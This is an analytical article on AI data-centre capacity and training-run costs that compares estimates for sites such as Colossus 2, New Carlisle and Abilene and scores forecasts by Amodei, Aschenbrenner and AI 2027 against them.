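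The estimate of Pryor's computing speed is less reliable than the estimate of its power. The speed estimate implies that the converted warehouse gets 1.9 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for Lake Mariner, where Anthropic uses Google's TPU v7 chips. Yet Epoch AI lists Pryor's chips as TPU v5p and v5e, which are older and slower than the v7. Google may have installed something newer than the v7 at Pryor. If the warehouse is only as efficient as Lake Mariner, the site has about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

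Google's more important clusters may be groups of sites. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* notes that Google has spent years building closely connected data centers around the border of Iowa and Nebraska. Epoch AI's figures from around June 2026 give Google's four sites there, in Omaha, Papillion, Lincoln and Council Bluffs, a total of about 510,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for Omaha raises the total to about 570,000. If the other three sites need as much power per unit of computing as Omaha, the group has nearly 700 MW of IT power and cost about $26 billion, but this is a rough guess because the sites have different generations of chips.

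Google has a second group of sites in central Ohio, in the same area as Prometheus. These sites, in New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster, had just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the same estimates. measuredai reports that Google and Meta were both aiming for a gigawatt of AI computing there by the end of 2026. Google also has large sites outside both groups, such as one in Bristow, Virginia, with 238 MW and an estimated cost of $9.0 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Google Bristow*.

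On these numbers, each of Google's two groups has about half the computing speed of Colossus 2. Google has been training models across several data centers since at least 2023, so it needs one enormous campus less than its rivals do, but it is still moving toward one. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Goodnight, a site it lists under Google DeepMind, would grow from 250,000 H100-equivalents that August to 2 million in October 2027, making it the largest site in the world.

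### Promises and capacity

The last column gives IT power. The companies' own promises mostly don't specify which kind of power they mean.

| Site | First promise | Latest promise | Operational by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | $3.3 billion (May 2024), opening in early 2026 (September 2025) | second building in 2028; about 2 GW more, possibly over a decade | 369 MW |
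| Fairwater Atlanta | none before it opened in October 2025 | none beyond the four buildings now running | 636 MW |
| Prometheus | 1 GW in 2026 | unchanged; July 2027 on Epoch AI's timeline | 471 MW observed, 676 MW expected by 30 November |
| Hyperion | $10 billion, 2 GW | over $50 billion, 5 GW; first phase in 2028 | none |
| New Carlisle | $11 billion, 2.2 GW | 2.2 GW; March 2028 on Epoch AI's timeline | 1,037 MW, or 910 MW without the October estimate |

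## Why single training runs cost far less than the clusters

By Epoch AI's estimates, at least four campuses had each cost more than $20 billion by December 2026. Training a single model at such a site cost far less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. At $2 per chip-hour, renting enough chips for 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, or 0.4% of what Colossus 2 had cost by June.

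### The cost of 10²⁶ operations

Kaplan's statement covers some models that advanced the frontier, and he added that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing went into Claude. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

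Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula to turn operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, it completes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. A cluster of a million H100-equivalents would finish that run in about three days.

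In practice, a company would probably use fewer chips for longer, because a run spread over a million chips loses more time to communication between them. A three-month run would need about 32,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Colossus 2. The run would also cost an owner less than a renter. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power, using Colossus 2 for the roughly two and a half days it would need would cost just under $60 million.

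The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions for 10²⁶ operations | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Time on a million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% utilization, $2 an hour | 70 million | $140 million | 2.9 days |
| The same with 8-bit numbers | 35 million | $70 million | 1.5 days |
| 16-bit numbers, 25% utilization, $2 an hour | 112 million | $225 million | 4.7 days |
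| Half the operations at 40% and half at 10% utilization, $2 an hour | 176 million | $350 million | 7.3 days |
| The same at $5 an hour | 176 million | $880 million | 7.3 days |

The last two rows allow for reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model generates its attempts one small piece at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching data from memory instead of calculating. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5% to 20% and their appendix 1% to 10%, so the true figure is very uncertain. Anthropic also has not published how it divides its computing operations between the two stages.

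An H100 typically rented for about $2 an hour in 2024, and that price still looks reasonable for long contracts. Oracle's deal with OpenAI works out to roughly $1.20 to $1.80 per H100-equivalent-hour at Abilene's ratio of computing to power. But *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year deals. At the $5 to $8 per GPU-hour that Anthropic pays SpaceX, the 70 million chip-hours would cost $350 million to $560 million.

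The example also leaves out salaries, data, failed runs and the experiments before the final run. Some of these cost much more than the final run. The most expensive row in the table is only 2.5% of the cost of Colossus 2.

### Estimates for individual models

Companies rarely publish what a model cost to train, so most figures come from outsiders. The table gives the rental cost of the final training run, which produced the released model.

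| Model | Final training run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about $80 million | Cottier and colleagues' estimate from rental prices |
| GPT-4o (2024) | $14 million to $70 million | Epoch AI's range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, priced as in the example |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | $5.6 million | GPU-hours published by DeepSeek |
| GPT-4.5 (early 2025) | about $390 million | size of the cluster and length of the run |
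| GPT-5 (2025) | probably less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's comparison of their training compute |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under about $140 million | Kaplan's limit, priced as in the example |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | at most about $4 billion | all the computing running at Abilene from January to August |

GPT-4.5 is the most expensive of these runs with a real estimate. Epoch AI had better evidence about the model's cluster than about its number of operations, so it worked from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. It based the cluster's size partly on satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona. Each range spans the 10th to 90th percentiles. Multiplying the geometric midpoints gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of $390 million. If the three uncertainties are independent, there is an 80% chance that the cost was between about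 $200 million and $750 million.

Epoch AI also concluded that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's total spending on research computing had grown. Further training would have taken more time, and OpenAI was reluctant to wait while competitors were releasing models. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more computing than GPT-4.5.

The best available evidence for the cost of training GPT-6 Astra is the capacity of the site where OpenAI trained it. At $2 per H100-equivalent-hour, three months in one Abilene building would cost about $560 million, and three months in two buildings about $1.1 billion. The upper limit in the table assumes that OpenAI used every running chip at Abilene for this model for eight months, which is very unlikely. That limit could be too low only if OpenAI also used a lot of computing at other sites or paid a much higher hourly rate.

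Kaplan wrote "most", so some Claude models may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought these probably included Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and perhaps Opus 5.5. He used 3 × 10²⁶ operations as an illustrative figure for Fable 5.0 and guessed 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. At the example's prices, these runs would cost $420 million and about $2.1 billion.

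Nesov first estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing, then halved that to 25,000 after Kaplan's article. Outside estimates for other companies' models could be wrong by as much, and Kaplan's remark suggests that they are more likely to be too high than too low.

### Where the rest of the capacity goes

Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's computing in 2024 is the most detailed for any leading company. Epoch AI started with spending figures that journalists obtained after OpenAI showed them to investors, then subtracted the estimated cost of the final training runs.

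| OpenAI's use of computing, 2024 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, unreleased models, synthetic data and other research | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Total | $6.8 billion | |

The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections. They also list research computing at $1 billion a year, spread over "multiple years", without saying how many. Epoch AI assumed two, which implies $2 billion of research spending in 2024. Adding $3 billion for training brings research and development to $5 billion. The serving figure excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

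Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu examined the spending that the companies disclosed when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of research computing spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose cost is hard to estimate. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

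Experiments take so much computing because researchers can't tell which ideas will work on a large model until they test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. In this model, doubling the computing with the same researchers gives 37% more progress. Quadrupling the labor, for example by having AI write the code, roughly doubles the progress each extra chip adds. Companies whose AI speeds up their research therefore have a reason to buy more chips for experiments, even if their final runs stay the same size. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, although he credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains in ability.

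Reinforcement learning is partly a research expense and partly a cost of the final run. It can also improve a model more cheaply than a bigger pretraining run can. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) uses Kaplan's data to show that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of abilities, compared with 149 for o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.

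Epoch AI assumed that the reasoning training of OpenAI's early o-series models, including a preview of o3, took 1% to 30% as many operations as training their base models. If the base model was GPT-4o, that is at most 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $21 million at 40% utilization or $84 million at 10%. The reasoning training therefore probably cost far less than the estimate for GPT-4.5, although the released o3 may have used more operations than the preview. This difference helps explain why companies did not make each final run ten times larger as soon as they had the chips.

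Companies also use models to write training data for other models. Generating this synthetic data takes the same kind of computing as answering users' questions, and nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of how much it takes.

Serving users has become one of the largest uses of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving. Its computing budget that year was about $17 billion, a third of its $50 billion commitment for 2026. Research therefore took just over $8 billion, which is close to the projection of about $9 billion that Epoch AI used elsewhere.

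If final training runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, they would have cost $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion in 2025. With the same shares in 2026, they would cost $2.5 billion. Each total is for all the models OpenAI released that year, and the shares may well have changed.

Anthropic also spends far more on computing than a single training run costs. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $109 million a day, so a run of 10²⁶ operations at $140 million would use up about 1.3 days of that spending. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so serving customers must take much of the computing.

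Anthropic has not published a full breakdown, but its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their computing. According to a Korean summary of it by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, safety research took 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026.

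Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 40% of the 15 million that existed worldwide in January 2026. This supports Epoch AI's view that most AI computing is used for something other than developing and running frontier models. Cloud companies rent some of the rest to other businesses, and companies such as Google and Meta need some for their own products.

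### How the forecasts of model cost turned out

Amodei forecast the rental cost of training a model, while Cottier and colleagues projected its amortized cost. The table compares each forecast with the most expensive model for which there is useful evidence.

| Forecast for one model | Date | Nearest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: about $1 billion | 2024 | GPT-4.5, about $390 million | too high, but within a factor of 3 |
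| Amodei: a few billion, earlier perhaps $10 billion | 2025 | GPT-5, probably less than GPT-4.5 | missed |
| Amodei: perhaps above $10 billion | 2026 | Grok 5, at most about $7 billion | very probably missed |
| Cottier and colleagues: about $1 billion, amortized | start of 2027 | GPT-6 Astra and Grok 5, costs unknown | undecided |

OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, so its cost is a fair test of Amodei's $1 billion figure. The estimate of $390 million is well below that, and on the ranges above, the chance that the true cost reached $1 billion is only a few percent. But Amodei allowed for an error of a factor of three when he described the models of November 2024, and $390 million is just within that margin. The available evidence suggests that his figure was too high but on the right scale. He may also have known of more expensive runs at other companies.

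His figures for 2025 were much further off. The largest campuses of mid-2025 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which would rent for about $2.6 billion over half a year at $2 an hour each. Training a model costing "a few billion" would therefore have required exclusive use of one of the world's largest campuses for six months or more, and no known model was trained that way. No single campus could have supported a $10 billion run.

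By 2026 there were nearly enough chips for a $10 billion run. At the example's prices, such a run would take 5 billion chip-hours and perform about 7 × 10²⁷ operations, 70 times Kaplan's limit for most of that year's Claude models. The best candidate for such a run is xAI's Grok 5, which was in training at Colossus 2 in June. Anthropic's contract leaves SpaceX a little over three quarters of the chips there. If Grok 5 had used all of those from mid-June to early December, the rent would have been about $7 billion at $2 per chip-hour and over $10 billion at $3, so the forecast isn't impossible. But SpaceX also needs chips for Grok's users, Cursor and experiments, so it would be surprising if one run had used almost all of them.

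Amodei's most aggressive forecast, from June 2024, ran to 2027, which is still to come. Nesov's guess of about $2.1 billion for the Claude model that starts pretraining in January 2027 suggests that even the forecast's low end, $10 billion, may be too high for Amodei's own company.

The trend in rental costs that Cottier and colleagues measured held up better. Extending it from GPT-4 gives about $500 million for a model released in early 2025, close to the estimate for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 fell below the trend, which was at roughly $700 million by the summer of 2025. For the end of 2026, the trend gives $2.6 billion, with a range of $1.3 billion to $5.9 billion if costs multiply by 2.1 to 3.1 each year, the 90% confidence interval for the growth rate.

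GPT-6 Astra would have reached the projected $1 billion in amortized cost only if OpenAI had given it about three fifths of Abilene's running time from January to August. Grok 5 could reach $1 billion more easily, with a third of SpaceX's share of Colossus 2 from mid-June to early December, because that share costs about $3 billion to own and run over the period. Without better information from either company, we can't tell whether the projection is right, but it is much more plausible than $10 billion.

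### Counting the whole cost of development

Defenders of the higher forecasts can reply that the cost of a model should include experiments as well as the final run. A company that spends nine dollars on experiments for every dollar on the final run needs to spend all ten to produce its next model. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024 when he counted the cost of GPT-4's whole cluster.

On this measure, Amodei's forecasts look accurate or slightly low. He expected models to cost $1 billion in 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing that year, and GPT-4.5 accounted for roughly four fifths of its spending on final runs. Assigning GPT-4.5 the same share of the experiments brings its cost to about $4 billion. OpenAI's spending on research computing rose to about $9 billion in 2025. If half of its 2026 budget goes to research, that is $25 billion, and a single flagship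 model could easily account for more than $10 billion of it.

This measure is better for a company planning how much money to raise, but it is harder to apply to one model because the same experiments can benefit several models, and some produce nothing useful. Any division of the cost between models is partly arbitrary.

Including experiments also doesn't match Amodei's statement that he was counting the rent for a training run. His starting figure of about $100 million for the models of 2023 is close to the rental cost of GPT-4's final run. If he had counted experiments for 2026 but not for 2023, he would have overstated the growth by perhaps a factor of ten.

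The hundredfold rise he expected between 2023 and 2026 fits a company's total computing budget much better. By You's figures, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose about 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes serving users, so it is not a development cost either, but it may explain why such growth seemed natural to someone planning Anthropic's budget.

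The cost of the final run remains the better guide to what a competitor must spend to catch up. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax devoted a relatively high share of its spending to final runs, which fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

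## The forecasts scored year by year

Forecasts of cluster size have been much more accurate than forecasts of the cost of a single training run. At the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the largest campus had at least as many chips as Aschenbrenner's trend required. The forecasts of a $100 billion cluster in 2027 or 2028 and a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 are not yet due, but they look much harder to meet.

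### The largest campus at the end of each year

Aschenbrenner's table has no row for 2025, so that year's target has to come from the rows on either side. His clusters grow tenfold in two years, which is a factor of √10, or about 3.16, in one year:

- chips: 100,000 × 3.16 = 316,000 H100-equivalents
- power: 100 MW × 3.16 = 316 MW
- price per H100-equivalent: $50,000 ÷ 1.35 = $37,000
- cost: 316,000 × $37,000 = $11.7 billion

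Situational Awareness assumes that a dollar buys about 35% more computing each year, and the price is based on that assumption. Under the same assumption, its "billions" for 2024 comes to about $5 billion and its "tens of billions" for 2026 to about $27 billion.

Colossus 2 is the largest campus at the end of 2026. In November, Epoch AI raised its estimates for the site from 946 MW to 1,246 MW of IT power and from 1.11 million to 1.475 million H100-equivalents. That puts Colossus 2 ahead of New Carlisle in power as well as computing speed. At $38 million per megawatt, it has cost about $47 billion.

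In each cell of the table, the forecast comes before the arrow and the result after it. Power figures are for the whole facility, at 1.4 times IT power for xAI's sites and 1.2 times for Amazon's. The last column gives the month a campus first reached the forecast number of chips or, for Microsoft, the month the site opened.

| Forecast | Compared with | Dollars | H100-equivalents | Power | Date |
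|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Colossus 1 | $5 billion → $5.3 billion | 100,000 → 100,000 | 100 MW → 195 MW | August 2024 → September 2024 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2025 (interpolated) | New Carlisle | $12 billion → $23.7 billion | 316,000 → 471,000 | 316 MW → 750 MW | August 2025 → October 2025 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2026 | Colossus 2 | $27 billion → $47 billion | 1 million → 1.475 million | 1 GW → 1.7 GW | August 2026 → June 2026 |
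| Pilz and colleagues, June 2026 | Colossus 2 in June | $14 billion → $25 billion, hardware only | 500,000 → 1.11 million | 600 MW → 1.3 GW | June 2026 → March 2026 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's fourth phase | Fairwater Wisconsin | up to $10 billion → $14 billion | none given | none given | around 2026 → April 2026 |

Aschenbrenner's forecasts pass in all three years. The dollar and power columns together count as one success per year, because Epoch AI calculates cost from power. The 2024 forecast deserves little credit because he published it in June 2024, about two months after xAI began work on the Memphis building. The 2026 forecast is more impressive, since he wrote it nine months before xAI bought the warehouse that became Colossus 2.

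The year-end comparison slightly favors him, because his rows strictly refer to August. In August 2024 the largest site in Epoch AI's data was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents, 20% below his target. A year later New Carlisle had 300,000, 5% below the target, and in August 2026 Colossus 2 had 1.11 million, 11% above it. If we instead extend his targets to the end of December, each becomes about 54% larger. On that basis, Colossus 1 had only two thirds of the chips required for 2024, while the results for 2025 and 2026 are within 5% of his trend.

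These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the data. For record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, and its dates to be within three months. Dividing the capacity estimates by 1.3 gives 362,000 H100-equivalents for New Carlisle at the end of 2025 and 1.13 million for Colossus 2 in November 2026, so both still pass. But the dates are too uncertain to establish whether the clusters of 2025 and 2026 were two months late and two months early, respectively.

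The result for 2025 doesn't depend on New Carlisle either. Outsiders estimated the opening date of its last four buildings that year. Without them, the site had 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta would have been the largest campus. Taking half of Epoch AI's current estimate for Atlanta, to count only the two buildings open at the time, gives about 385,000 H100-equivalents, 318 MW of IT power and $12 billion, which is close to the interpolated forecast.

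Aschenbrenner was more accurate about the size of the 2026 cluster than about its location. He mentioned rumors that a 1 GW cluster with 1.4 million H100-equivalents was being built in Kuwait. Colossus 2 has almost exactly that many H100-equivalents, but the five largest sites in Epoch AI's November ranking are all in the United States.

His power estimate was the weakest of the three. He assumed 1 kW per H100-equivalent at every date, but Colossus 1 needed nearly 2 kW of facility power and Colossus 2 needs about 1.2 kW. All three clusters therefore drew more power than he expected, even where they had roughly the number of chips he forecast.

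Pilz and colleagues' April 2025 forecast, which extrapolated from past growth, was too low. In June 2026, Colossus 2 had about twice the chips and power they had projected for that month. It matched their projection for June 2027 of 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW and $25 billion of hardware. Since August 2024, the record for a single campus has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year in Epoch AI's data, close to Aschenbrenner's 3.16 and well above the 2.5 of Pilz and colleagues. But the 3.3 estimate rests on only ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied the data randomly within their likely errors, the growth factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1.

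The table omits Amodei's figures for 2025 and 2026 because he was talking about the cost of a model. If he had meant the cost of a cluster, as DCD reported, his forecast would have been too low, because Colossus 1 passed $10 billion in February 2025, a year before the date he gave for that sum.

### When the same computing costs less

Computing has so far cost more than Aschenbrenner assumed. Had it cost less, his forecast could have come true in chips but failed in dollars. At Epoch AI's prices, an H100-equivalent, including its share of the rest of the cluster, cost $53,000 at Colossus 1, $50,000 at New Carlisle and $32,000 at Colossus 2. He had assumed $50,000, $37,000 and $27,000 for the corresponding years.

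A dollar therefore bought just under 30% more computing each year between the two Colossus sites, slightly less than his 35%. The whole decline in the cost of computing comes from better energy efficiency, because Epoch AI applies the same price per watt to every site. If construction at Colossus 2 was as cheap as SpaceX says, the figure for 2026 falls to about $24,000, below his assumption.

A company that had stopped at a million H100-equivalents in 2026 would have spent $24 billion to $32 billion, which is still "tens of billions". The total would fall below that range only if the price dropped below $10,000 per H100-equivalent. The 2026 verdict therefore holds, but partly because Aschenbrenner's dollar range was so wide.

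Whether the next clusters match a forecast could depend on whether they are scored by cost or by computing capacity. Epoch AI projects that Stargate's Shackelford campus will have 3.6 million H100-equivalents and cost $53.0 billion, or about $14,600 for each H100-equivalent. The Stargate plan of March 2024 called for "millions" of chips at a cost of up to $100 billion. Counted in H100-equivalents, Shackelford would reach "millions" for little more than half that amount. At Shackelford's projected cost, $100 billion would buy about 6.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.9 million at Colossus 1's cost when it opened.

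That outcome should not be scored as a plain failure, because the planners wanted a machine of a certain capability and the price was their estimate of what it would cost. But someone who used the $100 billion figure to plan for financing or electricity would have prepared for too large a project. The chip and dollar verdicts should stay separate because they are relevant to different practical questions.

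### Linked campuses and whole fleets

Counting linked campuses as one cluster changes some of the totals but none of the verdicts on the forecasts up to 2026. According to Epoch AI's data, Google's three operating sites near the Iowa–Nebraska border had about 183,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, almost twice as many as Colossus 1. A year later, Amazon's New Carlisle and Madison sites together had about 680,000.

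By late 2026, linking sites adds surprisingly little computing power. The two Fairwater sites together have fewer H100-equivalents than Colossus 2 alone, and Amazon's three sites for Anthropic have about as many.

Amazon's three-site group comes closer to $100 billion than any single campus. If the other two sites need as much power per H100-equivalent as New Carlisle, the three have about 1.9 GW of IT power and cost about $72 billion. This cost estimate is probably too high, since newer chips at Madison would need less power and Amazon doesn't pay Nvidia's prices. It is also unclear whether the group counts as one cluster, since Epoch AI describes training across several campuses as uncommon and so far demonstrated only on a smaller scale than the largest clusters.

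The $100 billion forecasts score differently when measured against a company's whole fleet instead of a single cluster. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, OpenAI's fleet would be worth $57 billion at the end of 2025 and $150 billion to $180 billion at the end of 2026. It would have passed $100 billion around the middle of 2026, before the dates Amodei and Microsoft gave for a $100 billion cluster.

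Neither forecast described a fleet, so this does not count in favor of either. Aschenbrenner's table would make no sense if its figures were read the same way, as fleet totals, because OpenAI's fleet was already about 600 MW at the end of 2024, six times his figure for that year.

*AI 2027* forecast the size of its fictional leading company's computing fleet. OpenAI is the natural comparison because its computing is better documented than its rivals'. Dean's figures date from April 2025, so the first-year forecast looked only eight months ahead.

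| One company's fleet | Forecast for 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 GW | 1.9 GW | 6 GW | 5–6 GW, outside forecasts |
| Cost of equipment | $100 billion | $57–72 billion | $200 billion | $150–230 billion |
| Yearly cost of computing | $12.5 or $16 billion | about $17 billion | $30 or $40 billion | $50 billion planned |
| H100-equivalents late in the year | 2.5 million | 1.0–1.6 million | at least 5 million | about 4–6 million |

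The equipment costs for OpenAI cover both possible meanings of "gigawatt", facility power and IT power. The chip range for 2025 runs from a fleet as inefficient as Colossus 1 to one as efficient as Abilene. The range for 2026 assumes the roughly fourfold growth that Epoch AI expects.

By the same rule, *AI 2027*'s power forecast for 2025 passes, its forecasts for chips and equipment cost miss, and its forecast for yearly spending is too low. Its 2026 forecasts are on course to do better. *AI 2027* seems to have assumed that the leader would replace its older chips faster, since it got the power almost exactly right but overestimated how much computing that power would supply.

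Its forecast for a single site looks much worse. In the scenario, the largest centralized cluster in early 2027 is a Chinese project with 2 million H100-equivalents and 2 GW of power. The Chinese site with the most computing in Epoch AI's database is Alibaba's in Zhangbei, which had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. In November, Epoch AI cut its estimates for two Huawei sites to 81,000 and 53,000. Epoch AI may have missed a large Chinese site because its database focuses on the United States, but a site matching the scenario would need about fifteen times as much computing as Zhangbei. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have 1.8 million H100-equivalents in February 2027, which is far closer to the scenario's figures.

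### Total spending compared with Aschenbrenner's path

Aschenbrenner's forecast of total AI investment can be checked against spending by the largest technology companies. Tom's Hardware put the combined 2025 capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at about $410 billion. Quartz (2026) put it at $413 billion, up from $224 billion in 2024. In October 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total as much as $740 billion.

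| Year | Aschenbrenner's world AI investment | Four companies' capital expenditure | AI share at which the four alone meet the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | $224 billion | 67% |
| 2025 | $274 billion (interpolated) | $413 billion | 66% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | up to $740 billion, planned | 68% |

The four companies' spending grew by a factor of 3.3 in two years, the same as his forecast. The comparison isn't exact, because the companies' totals also include ordinary cloud servers, offices, land, and Amazon's warehouses and delivery network. His figure covers only AI, but worldwide, so it includes Oracle, xAI, smaller cloud companies, and everyone outside the United States.

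The companies don't publish the AI share of their spending, but a cautious lower estimate is possible. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought that AI had added $50 billion to $100 billion to their yearly spending by 2024. If the other $124 billion to $174 billion they spent that year was not for AI, and non-AI spending has stayed at that level, that leaves $50 billion to $100 billion for AI in 2024, $240 billion to $290 billion in 2025 and $565 billion to $615 billion in 2026.

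On this estimate, the four companies fell short of the world forecast in 2024, roughly matched it in 2025 and will exceed it in 2026 if they carry out their plans. The real figures are probably higher, because the companies were already buying AI chips before 2024 and had cut other spending to make room for more. Aschenbrenner's investment forecast for 2026 has therefore very likely come true, even counting only these four companies.

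Two physical measures agree with the spending figures. The first is chip shipments. He estimated that the industry would ship 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and about 100 million in 2028. At a constant growth rate, that implies about 16 to 28 million for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025, including the much smaller sales of earlier years.

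His second forecast was that the world's AI chips would use as much power in 2026 as 5% of US electricity production. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks can draw 20.4 GW and typically use 60 to 80% of that capacity. They hold about 46% of the world's AI computing, according to the December estimate in Epoch AI's methodology. If the remaining chips need similar amounts of power, the world total averages about 31 GW, or just over 6% of US production. Because the tracked sites' share of AI computing is uncertain, the figure could be anywhere from 3% to 11%. The forecast was about right, but this is a weak test of it.

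His forecast rises much more steeply after 2027. Vanguard reports a consensus forecast of $1.1 trillion in spending by the largest cloud companies in 2027, enough to meet his forecast of $1 trillion if nearly all of it goes to AI or if other buyers make up the difference. But the consensus then stays at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year, while his forecast rises to $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. McKinsey's longer-range estimate, quoted by Quartz, is also far lower, at $5.2 trillion invested in data centers by 2030, compared with nearly $16 trillion in his forecast for 2025 to 2030.

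The consensus could easily be too low, as recent projections have been. In 2025 the four companies spent nearly 30% more than they planned early that year. Quartz gave a projection of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026, which the plans in October exceeded. But errors of 10 to 30% are far too small to close a sevenfold gap in 2030.

### The $100 billion cluster due around 2028

Starting from a round 1 GW at the end of 2026, Aschenbrenner's trend of tenfold growth every two years leads to 10 GW at the end of 2028, while the trend from Pilz and colleagues, doubling every year, leads to 4 GW. The table adds a third growth rate, the doubling every ten months that Epoch AI has measured for the largest site since mid-2024. Costs are based on $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

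| Growth in power | End of 2028 | Cost | End of 2030 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every two years | 10 GW | $300–400 billion | 100 GW | $3–4 trillion |
| Doubling every ten months | 5.3 GW | $160–210 billion | 28 GW | $0.8–1.1 trillion |
| Doubling every year | 4 GW | $120–160 billion | 16 GW | $480–640 billion |

Colossus 2 already has about 1.7 GW of facility power, and starting from that level would make every figure about 70% larger. Even the slowest of these growth rates therefore leads to a $100 billion campus by the end of 2028.

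The sites under construction are smaller than any of the three trends implies. These are the largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking of planned capacity, plus Shackelford.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 4.5 million | $85.7 billion | May 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million | $72.9 billion | March 2028 |
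| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 5.1 million | about $66 billion | late 2028, probably later |
| Hyperion, first phase | 1,632 MW | 4.1 million | $61.8 billion | January 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 1.8 million | $58.0 billion | February 2027 |
| Shackelford | 1,400 MW | 3.6 million | $53.0 billion | by the end of 2028 |

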